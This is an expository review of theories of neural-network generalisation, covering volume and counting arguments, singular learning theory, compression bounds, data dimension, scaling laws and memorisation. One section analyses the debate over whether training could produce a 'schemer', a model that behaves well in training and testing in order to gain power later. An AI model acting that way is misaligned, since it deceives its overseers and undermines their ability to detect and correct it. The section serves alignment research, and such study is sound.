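Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those that don't. If so, almost any method that fits the data well will probably find a solution that generalises.

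*Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?* (Martinetz and Martinetz, 2023) shows when a network that fits its training set should also generalise. A setting of the weights with a true error rate of E classifies all n random training examples correctly with probability (1 − E)ⁿ. With 32 examples, a setting with a 5% error rate has a 19% chance of fitting them all, and one with a 30% error rate has about a 1 in 90,000 chance. Among the settings that fit, those with 5% error therefore outnumber those with 30% error, unless they were more than about 17,000 times rarer to begin with.

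More generally, call a setting bad if its error is at least ε above the lowest achievable, and let g be the share of all settings within ε/2 of the lowest. Comparing average volumes, the share of bad settings among those that fit is at most

(1/g) e^(−εn/2)

If ε is 0.2 and one setting in a million is good, this gives at most 0.2% for 200 examples. For 100 examples, it gives 4,500%, which guarantees nothing. The parameter count doesn't appear in the formula, so adding parameters weakens the guarantee only if it makes good settings a smaller share of the total. The theorem doesn't specify that share for a real network and task.

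### Where gradient descent does better

Chiang and colleagues' comparison depended heavily on how they set up gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated it with 16 handwritten noughts and sevens. Guess and check got 82.8% of test digits right. Gradient descent got 83.6% when it started from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, and 96.3% when it started from the smaller weights that people normally use.

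The large starting weights had produced large scores, so by the time the network classified the last training image correctly, its loss was close to zero and gradient descent nearly stopped. The original comparison had also matched networks by their loss after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in slides on the work that without this matching, gradient descent "would perform much much better".

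Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them. So on training sets this small, gradient descent finds solutions that are better than typical ones and that leave a wider margin between the training examples and the boundary between the classes.

In the same experiment, making the networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but hardly changed those of guess and check, so the benefit of extra width came from the training method. Making them deeper lowered accuracy with guess and check, and lowered or failed to improve it with gradient descent. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

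Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments against the hypothesis had used tiny training sets, while a study that supported it had used much larger ones. They examined the range in between. Random guessing would take far too many tries there, because a random function would match 32 two-way labels only about once in four billion tries, and each further example doubles that number. They therefore allowed each weight only two values and estimated how many of the possible settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this, they used a random walk through the settings that becomes less likely to return to combinations it has often visited, and estimated how common each combination is from the penalties that build up.

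The experiments compared gradient descent with random sampling on three networks and two image collections, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. This trend would reconcile the earlier results and suggests that the training method matters most when examples are scarce.

Another experiment also shows the limits of the volume hypothesis on small datasets. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, so it is a possible solution when only those 600 are available. It generalises much better than any network trained on the 600 alone. To investigate why training on the small set never finds this solution, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, moved each network's parameters in 500 random directions and measured the distance at which the loss on the small set exceeded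 0.1. The region around the better solution was much smaller than the region around the solution found by training on the small set.

As Fan and colleagues added data, both regions shrank, but the one around the worse solution shrank faster. With enough data, the better solution took up relatively more space, and training could find it. The flattest solution on a small dataset is therefore not the best one available. (The order of the volumes was sometimes different on two artificial tasks, a spiral and modular arithmetic.)

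Volume can rule out very bad solutions even when it doesn't select the best ones, because very bad solutions tend to fill less space. When Fan and colleagues trained networks to also fit extra images with false labels, the resulting solutions nearly always filled less space than ordinary ones. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found the same for badly overfitting solutions on a small spiral task, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that overfit networks occupy smaller regions.

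### What the theorems add

Proofs about random fitting networks disagree, as the experiments do. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. The table has a simple structure. In the easiest case, every row is a multiple of the same row. They proved that for some types of unit, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. Gradient descent still generalises in at least one such case.

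Multiplying very wide random layers gives a table whose entries are nearly independent, so matching some measurements doesn't help predict the rest. Multiplying many random layers instead gives a table close to the simple structure. This bias suits the task if the true table has that structure, and Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check then becomes nearly perfect as depth increases.

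Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for networks with ReLU units. They considered parameters drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true rule, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about

wdWD/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The reason is that one can embed the small network in the large one in a vast number of ways, and all of these predict well. A weaker version holds even if some of the training labels are false.

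The bound is smaller when the network can represent a simpler explanation of the data, but it is loose. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 is enough and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000. This is far less than the large network's roughly nine million weights, but still far more than the number of examples in a small dataset.

Gradient descent therefore still explains several things. It finds solutions that fit in a reasonable time, which guessing can't do beyond a few dozen examples. It also finds better solutions than guessing does on the smallest training sets, and it accounts for the benefit of making networks wider. Mingard and colleagues attribute basic generalisation mostly to the network's built-in bias, but add that gradient descent probably also allows networks to learn useful features. They suspect that this is why deep networks outperform other methods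 on large datasets, and that biases from training account for much of the progress in models such as GPT-4.

### Singular learning theory

The experiments above estimate volume by sampling. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes it mathematically. It asks how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

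V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more settings do almost as well as the best.

The table compares two losses by the share of all parameter settings that give a loss below ε. Each loss has parameters a and b between −1 and 1. The regular loss a² + b² is zero only when both parameters are zero, and its λ is 1. The loss (ab)² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its solutions form a cross, and its λ is 1/2.

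| ε | Loss a² + b² | Loss (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

Making the requirement a hundred times stricter cuts the first share by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 7. Both models have two parameters, but the second behaves as if it had one. Neural networks contain many such products, because each layer multiplies the outputs of the one before by its own weights. The LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* concludes that models described as overparameterised aren't really so.

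The theory assumes Bayesian learning, which weights each setting by how well it explains the data. With n examples, settings whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the local minimum lose most of their weight. The volume that remains is about (1/n)^λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n. A region of parameter space with minimum average loss L therefore has a total cost of roughly

nL + λ log n

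and most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest cost. Suppose a crude rule has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50.

| Examples n | Cost of the crude rule | Cost of the accurate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 169 | 395 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 961 |

The crude rule is favoured until there are about 7,100 examples. On small datasets, a low λ matters more than a close fit, which gives a kind of automatic protection against overfitting. This resembles Fan and colleagues' finding that a better solution can exist long before training has enough data to find it. If the model can represent the true rule, Watanabe's theory also gives the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions on new data as about λ/n. For a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters.

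*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Joar Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. One could design a model in which a useless, complicated function filled most of the parameter space and had the lowest λ. The theory would apply equally well to this model, but the model would learn real tasks badly. The theory takes λ as given, so it doesn't explain why ordinary networks have a low λ for the functions that matter in practice. Its formulas also describe what happens as the number of examples grows towards infinity, whereas the puzzle is why networks do well with few.

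Supporters of the theory can reply that it at least identifies the quantity that has to be small. Researchers can now estimate a local version of λ for trained networks and follow it during training, so they can investigate the remaining question. Some also hope to connect λ with the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which would link it to the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured. Skalse's objection stands until someone makes that connection for realistic networks. λ measures a model's size better than the parameter count does, but the theory doesn't yet explain why solutions with small λ suit real tasks.

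### Charging a model for its description length

Some guarantees work for any number of examples and any training method. They charge a model for the number of bits it takes to describe. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a standard version. If someone fixes a way of encoding models before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

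error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the model's description length in bits and n is the number of examples. A single bad model is unlikely to look good on many examples by luck. But with enough models to choose from, one of them will. There are at most 2^K models with descriptions of K bits, so a short description means that there were few chances for a lucky fit.

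Take a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, and set δ to 0.05. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is

√((6,931 + 3) / 100,000) = 0.26

so a model with no training errors gets at least 74% of new cases right. With 500 examples, the same model has a bound of 2.63, which guarantees nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1. To get back to a gap of about 0.26 with 500 examples, the description must shrink to roughly 100 bits, about as much as three ordinary 32-bit parameters. At this level of accuracy, each bit costs about five examples. To bring the gap down to 0.1, each bit costs about 35.

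A network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits to store without compression, so the bound is useful only if the trained network can be compressed to far fewer bits. This is sometimes possible. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6%, holding with at least 95% probability, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. By the formula above, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 4,000 bits to get this bound. The previous section's bound for training in a random subspace used the same reasoning.

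PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") reduce the penalty for description length by describing a region of parameter space instead of a single point. A region that fills a thousandth of the possible parameter space takes only about 10 bits to describe. Large volume and short description are therefore closely related, and λ log n is a penalty of the same kind, measured in natural logarithms instead of bits.

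A bound that fails with 500 examples doesn't show that the model will predict badly, since networks often predict well after training on so few. The bound also doesn't explain why training produces networks that compress well, but unlike VC dimension, it depends on the solution that training finds.

Wilson uses these bounds to argue that overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent are not specific to neural networks and do not require new theories. He says they share a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but favours simple solutions when they fit. His main example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. In simulations with different amounts of data and different target curves, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. It used the higher terms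 only when they were needed to fit the data, so a smaller dataset did not require a smaller model.

The argument is a persuasive answer to the claim that large models must overfit, but it explains less convincingly why networks have the bias they do. Wilson suggests that larger networks favour simple solutions because these fill a growing share of the parameter space, and he cites the guess-and-check experiments as evidence that the bias of gradient descent isn't necessary. But Peleg and Hein had found that extra width helps only with gradient descent, at least on very small training sets. Wilson describes the reason for the stronger bias in larger models as an open question.

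Researchers had to change the bounds to extend them to language models, because the loss on a word has no upper limit and successive words aren't independent. Wilson reports that the bounds now give informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters, and that recent bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can be compressed to a smaller size. These guarantees depend on very large amounts of text, so they offer little help to someone training a language model from scratch on a few hundred documents.

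### The dispute over counting arguments in AI alignment

Some AI risk researchers make a similar counting argument about goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the worry that a model might be a "schemer", behaving well in training only because this would help it gain power later. Far more goals could lead a model to scheme than would make it behave well for the intended reasons, so if training selects for good behaviour alone, one might expect it to produce a schemer.

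Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Yet networks generalise. They concluded that being able to list the possibilities is no reason to treat them as equally likely, and that without this assumption, the argument for scheming gives no reason to expect scheming.

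Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that the overfitting argument fails because it counts functions rather than the parameter settings or programs it should count. Counting those might still favour scheming if many settings lead to it or if it is a simple way to score well. Others read the argument for scheming more loosely, as a reason not to assign scheming a very low probability when nobody knows which goals training favours.

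The overfitting case supports Belrose and Pope's point that a long list of possibilities is not evidence without some estimate of how likely training is to reach each one. But it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Good results on held-out data rule out models that make mistakes on similar data, whereas a schemer would behave well on both the training and test data and behave differently only in situations that neither contains. Settling the question by counting would require knowing how much of a large model's parameter space leads to each kind of goal, and how training moves through that space. The sampling experiments measured only how well much simpler networks predict new data, not what goals networks have.

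## Does the dimension of the data decide how many examples are needed?

A network's bias towards simple functions helps only if it suits the task, so part of the explanation must lie in the data. The intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples vary, is usually far below the number of raw inputs. A low intrinsic dimension makes learning easier, and many people think the number of examples a network needs depends on it, but it can't explain on its own why networks manage with so few.

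### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a model relies only on similar inputs having similar outputs. To predict well everywhere, it needs a training example close to every possible input. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1, ten examples at a spacing of 0.1 are enough. Two such numbers form a square, which takes 100 examples, and d numbers form a d-dimensional cube, which takes 10^d. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. By this count, 500 examples are too few to cover three dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

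Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on or near a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional even though it sits in a three-dimensional room. A model that only has to predict well on the manifold needs enough examples to cover the manifold, not the entire space around it.

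### Measuring dimension from neighbours

One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between examples. On a line, a search that reaches twice as far finds twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it finds four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. In high dimensions, then, an example's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ are the distances from an example to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

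d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) for j from 1 to k − 1)

Distances of 5, 7.5 and 10 give a dimension of about 2, while distances of 9, 9.5 and 10 give about 13. In practice, researchers average the logarithms over many examples before dividing.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to several image collections. The estimates depend on how many neighbours the method uses.

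| Images | Pixel values per image | Estimate from 3 neighbours | Estimate from 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

To check their method, Pope and colleagues used a program that generates photographs of dogs from 128 input numbers. If all but ten of these are fixed at zero, the images can vary in at most ten independent ways, and the estimates came out close to ten. With 64 or 128 inputs free, however, the estimates from 10,000 images never rose above 33. The true dimension may also have been lower than 64 or 128, since the number of free inputs is only an upper limit. On CIFAR-10, the four methods they compared gave estimates of 7, 11, 21 and 96, though they found the other three less accurate than their own on generated images.

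An estimator can also return a plausible number when the intrinsic dimension is undefined. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives the example of modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The figures for photographs are best read as evidence that the dimension is far below the number of pixels, not as exact counts.

### Does lower dimension make learning easier?

Pope and colleagues used the same image generator to test whether dimension affects learning. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell two breeds of dog apart, using images with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. The network fitted every training image each time, but it needed more examples to reach a given test error when the images could vary in more ways. They then kept all 128 inputs free and varied the image size from 16 pixels on a side to 256. The largest images had 256 times as many pixel values as the smallest, but the number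 of examples needed hardly changed.

The second result applies to redundant pixels. Resizing an image copies or drops pixels, so the larger images contained little new information. When Pope and colleagues instead added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, both the estimated dimension and the number of examples needed went up. The estimates can be far too low, however. The noise varied in up to 2,560 independent ways, but the highest estimate was 197.

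Among collections of real photographs, those with lower estimated dimension were generally easier to learn. This pattern was less consistent with few training images, the case most relevant to this report. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is one of several factors, including how well separated the classes are.

### Why low dimension is not enough

Even if the lowest estimate of ImageNet's dimension is right, covering a 26-dimensional cube at a spacing of 0.1 would take 10²⁶ examples. A 26-dimensional grid made from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would have fewer than two points along each side. Real images don't fill a cube evenly, and they vary much more in some directions than in others, so the count is only a rough guide. But it exceeds the number of training images by a factor of about 10²⁰, and a better description of the data's shape is unlikely to close a gap of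 that size.

The count is so high because it assumes that the output at one point gives no information about the output further away. If the output is a linear function of 26 numbers, 27 noise-free examples generally determine it everywhere. If it depends on only two of the 26, and training can identify which two, the problem is effectively two-dimensional. The functions that networks learn from photographs must also have some structure of this kind, though it is probably much more complicated.

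In d dimensions, the distance from a new example to the nearest of n training examples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it in 26 dimensions takes 67 million times as much data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, make explicit that a nearby example is useful only if neither the true function nor the trained network changes much over that distance. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, discuss error bounds that grow with the intrinsic dimension and the steepness of the network's function, but not necessarily with the number of parameters.

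Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, proved that low dimension doesn't guarantee that learning is feasible, even when the manifold has no sharp bends. Their hard case is a one-dimensional curve that winds through an n-dimensional cube, where n is the number of inputs. Halving each side of the cube divides it into 2ⁿ regions, and the curve passes through exponentially many of them, so covering it takes a great many points even though it is one-dimensional. On such curves, some functions that a network with one hidden layer can represent are exponentially hard to learn. The proof covers methods that learn from approximate averages over the data, including an idealised form of gradient descent.

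If a manageable number of examples can cover the manifold, however, interpolating between them is enough to learn any network of limited depth and size. The manifold's volume therefore matters as well as its dimension. Kiani and colleagues think real data probably fall between these two cases, since the data's dimension seems to vary from one region to another. The hardness result shows that the manifold hypothesis alone can't explain why photographs are easy to learn. It doesn't show that they are hard to learn, because it is about worst-case functions on worst-case curves.

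### Dimension and scaling laws

Dimension might still determine how quickly predictions improve. As networks or training sets grow, the test loss often falls as a power law, called a scaling law:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters or examples. If the exponent α is 0.5, multiplying N by ten lowers the loss by 68%. An early estimate of α for language models, with N as the number of parameters, was 0.076, which means that ten times as many parameters lower the loss by only 16%.

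Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that α is about 4/d. Their argument resembles the covering count. If a network uses its N parameters to divide a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes, each small cube has side s = N^(−1/d). Networks with ReLU units compute functions made of straight pieces. If the true function is smooth, a straight piece misses it only because of its curvature, by an amount proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

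To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate others with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the dimension from the outputs of the trained network's last hidden layer, so it reflects what the network uses for the task as well as how the data vary. The exponents matched 4/d closely, as did those of small image networks on CIFAR-10. For the language model GPT-2, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but they measured at least 90. They had found their estimates reliable only for dimensions up to about 20.

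An exponent larger than 4/d doesn't contradict the theory, which gives 4/d as the slowest improvement to expect. Networks can learn a function faster if it has simple structure. When the target was the sum of one function of three inputs and another of six, the loss fell at the rate expected for six dimensions rather than nine. But this makes the theory harder to refute, because structure in the task can explain any such exponent.

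Bahri and colleagues extended the argument from parameters to training examples. They found that the 4/d rule again worked for networks trained to imitate other networks, but describe the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear". Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it a lot. This supports the view that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. The rule is meant for overparameterised networks. When examples far outnumbered parameters, the loss instead approached its limit in proportion to 1/n, whatever the dataset.

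### Later tests of the link

Particle physics provides a cleaner test because the dimension is known exactly. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to predict a quantity that determines how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. If the collision produces m particles, the outcome varies in d = 3m − 4 independent ways. The exponents were at least about 4/d for every process except those that produce two particles. The functions for these two-particle processes have sharp spikes near many of the data points, which may break the assumption of smoothness.

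The rule did poorly at forecasting how much data is needed. For one process with four outgoing particles, d is 8 and 4/d is 0.5, but the measured exponent was 0.94. Reaching the target precision took about 17,000 examples, whereas a forecast based on 0.5 gave 560,000. Two short training runs, on 100 and 320 examples, were enough to estimate the exponent and predict the right number.

For language, the evidence conflicts. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) proved that for functions with limited steepness, the squared error can fall at least as fast as n^(−2/(2+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. This result assumes less smoothness than the 4/d rule and gives a slower rate. In 26 dimensions, halving the error at this rate would take about 16,000 times as many examples, compared with about 90 times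 under the 4/d rule. They then trained language models on web text, database code and simple stories. The measured exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions.

That is close, but the measured values span only 0.05. The predictions also depend on a dimension of roughly 15 for web text, while Sharma and Kaplan, who sampled the text differently, measured at least 90 for GPT-2. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calculates the dimension from published exponents, using d = 2/α, and gets 26 from one scaling law for language models and 5.7 from a later one. It attributes the higher figure to insufficient training of the largest models. Because estimates of the dimension of language range from about 6 to at least 90 depending on the method, a match with one of them is weak evidence.

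Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent without using a dimension at all. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model can detect the relation only if it has seen enough text to distinguish it from chance. More text therefore lets the model use a longer stretch of preceding words. If the relation between words n places apart weakens like n^(−β), and the remaining uncertainty about the next word shrinks like n^(−γ), the exponent is

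α = γ/(2β)

Both quantities can be estimated independently of the scaling law. The formula gives an exponent of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and both values agreed with the loss of trained models. Havrilla and Liao had measured at most 0.15 on the same stories, so the measured exponent depends on the set-up. Cagnetta and colleagues tested relations spanning a few dozen words, far fewer than current language models can use.

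Two other accounts give dimension a smaller role. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) derives the exponent from how quickly the variance of the data falls from one direction to the next, and treats the intrinsic dimension as a consequence of that decline. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents, while the data and the network's design change only the constant in front of the power law. The dimension argument doesn't predict that constant, which matters at least as much as the exponent for someone with a few hundred examples.

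### Inside or outside the training data

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. It is one way to make precise the common explanation that a network predicts well by filling in between its training examples. The paper calls a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. This is a different meaning of interpolation from fitting the training data exactly.

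For points spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using a few randomly chosen features from the 512 that a pretrained ResNet-18 computes. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images.

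| Images | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Using all 512 features could only lower these percentages, because an image outside the hull when some of the features are used is also outside it when all of them are used.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't help new points fall inside the hull of the examples. A circle is one-dimensional, but a new point on it always lies outside the hull of the other points, because straight lines between those points cut across the inside of the circle. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which is two for a circle and can be very large for a curve that bends in many directions.

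The circle also shows why prediction can be easy outside the hull. With 100 points spread around the circle, any new point on it has a close neighbour, so a smooth function is easy to predict there. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. For small datasets, checking whether a new point is inside the hull is often uninformative. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that with more dimensions than examples, a new point almost never falls inside. For example, if a dataset had 100 patients with 200 measurements each, nearly every future patient would fall outside the hull.

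Later work has therefore looked at how far outside the hull new examples lie. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the distance for CIFAR-10 test images at about 27% of the hull's diameter, and argues that the boundaries a network learns inside the hull largely determine how it classifies images just outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022), a follow-up, found that image classification still requires significant extrapolation with only 64 features. Distance is more informative than whether a point is inside the hull, but it doesn't show whether the network's learned rule still holds there. A scan from the hospital that supplied the training data and one from an unfamiliar machine may both lie slightly outside the hull, but the prediction for the second is much riskier.

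## When does a network store its examples and when does it learn the rule?

If the training data has structure, a network can learn the rule behind it, but a large network can also fit the data by storing the examples one by one. Which it does depends partly on how much information it can hold.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

A language model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer from its training text, or it may have learned to multiply. To separate the two, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by compression. A model that assigns a text the probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. They compared the trained model with a reference model that had learned general patterns from a much larger collection of text:

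unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever model predicts the text better

Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰. Encoding the sentence takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, so the trained model has memorised 40 bits about the sentence. Whatever the reference model can predict equally well counts as generalisation.

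To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 symbols, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Recording one symbol takes 11 bits, so a sequence holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Models with up to 20 million parameters stored small training sets completely. As the sets grew, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,000 sequences.

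Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average amount of data stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store a dataset.

Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Their networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and they trained them with dropout and strong weight decay, which both discourage memorisation. Each of their examples also had one random label to store, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a sequence. The measurements don't show which of these differences matters most, but capacity in bits depends on the training method and the task as well as on the number of parameters.

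Even at the lower rate, a network can have more than enough capacity to memorize a small dataset. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 166,000 bits. If image networks store 0.8 bits per parameter, the small Inception network from the random-label experiment could store nearly eight times that much.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. Unintended memorisation grew with the training set until it approached the model's capacity, then fell as the models relied more on general patterns. Test loss followed a double descent curve, rising as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, both measured in bits, and dropping quickly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they suggest is that a model without room for every example must reuse parameters for what the examples have in common.

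A model with 20 million parameters, trained on about 65,000 sequences of mostly English text, tended to memorise most strongly the sequences with the rarest words. Of the twenty most memorised sequences, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. But reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorised it, because when the training set was large enough, models completed sequences they had never seen about as often as sequences they were trained on.

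### Generalisation long after a perfect fit

Networks sometimes learn a rule even when they have room to store every example, so a lack of room can't be the only reason they learn rules. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, which works like division on a clock with 97 hours. On a clock with 7 hours, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, and 10 o'clock is the same as 3 o'clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it couldn't use the fact that 12 comes after 11.

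The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. The answers in that half contain about 31,000 bits. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the network's roughly 400,000 parameters could have stored ten times that much.

At first the network seemed only to store its examples. It got nearly all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps, while its accuracy on the other half of the table stayed near chance until about step 100,000. Accuracy on these unseen entries then rose to nearly perfect by step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Early stopping would have prevented it, because the validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling.

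The delay was longest on the smallest training sets from which the network could still generalise. In a task on combining permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and unseen entries rose nearly together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other measures, but it was not essential, since the network in the division example trained without it.

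Longer training did not always help. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the 100,000-step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. Grokking is also much weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only mildly and with a slightly unusual training set-up. Someone with a few hundred medical records therefore has little reason to expect that a network that has memorised them will learn the rule with more training.

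### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye explain grokking as a race between storing the examples and learning the rule. For networks of different sizes, they measured how many epochs each took to fit random labels and how many it took to get 99% of unseen division problems right. The random labels contained as much information as the training half of the division table. Song and Ye repeated these measurements for the ten primes from 97 to 139.

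The time needed to memorise depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f) epochs

By this formula, a network takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise the labels if they would fill half its capacity, but a network twice as large takes about 190. Doubling the number of parameters also speeds up generalisation, but only by a factor of about two.

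Small networks generalised first, even when they could have stored the whole training set. Larger networks memorised first and generalised after a delay. The size at which every run showed a delay closely tracked the size at which the time to memorise and the time to generalise crossed, but was typically about a third smaller. Larger networks generally learned the rule in fewer epochs than small ones, but they memorised the training set even sooner.

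More data affects whether a network memorises its examples before it learns the rule, because the table grows with the square of the prime and takes longer to memorise. Song and Ye used their formulas to predict that above a prime of about 168, no size of network would show a delay in every run. The actual limit was somewhat higher. Some sizes still showed a delay in every run at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

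These experiments cover only modular arithmetic, where a short, exact rule exists. The measured time to generalise may include some time spent memorising, and the formulas need new constants for each training set-up. The results on depth were inconclusive.

### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

A single rule determines every entry in an arithmetic table, but photographs and sentences come in many subgroups, some very rare. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the best predictor for such data has to memorise.

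Suppose a collection of n bird photographs includes just one of a kiwi at night, and nothing in the others helps to identify it. Memorising its label will help with future photographs if about one in n of all bird photographs is like it, but not if it is an anomaly that will never recur. A single example doesn't show which is the case, so a learning method has to memorise both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

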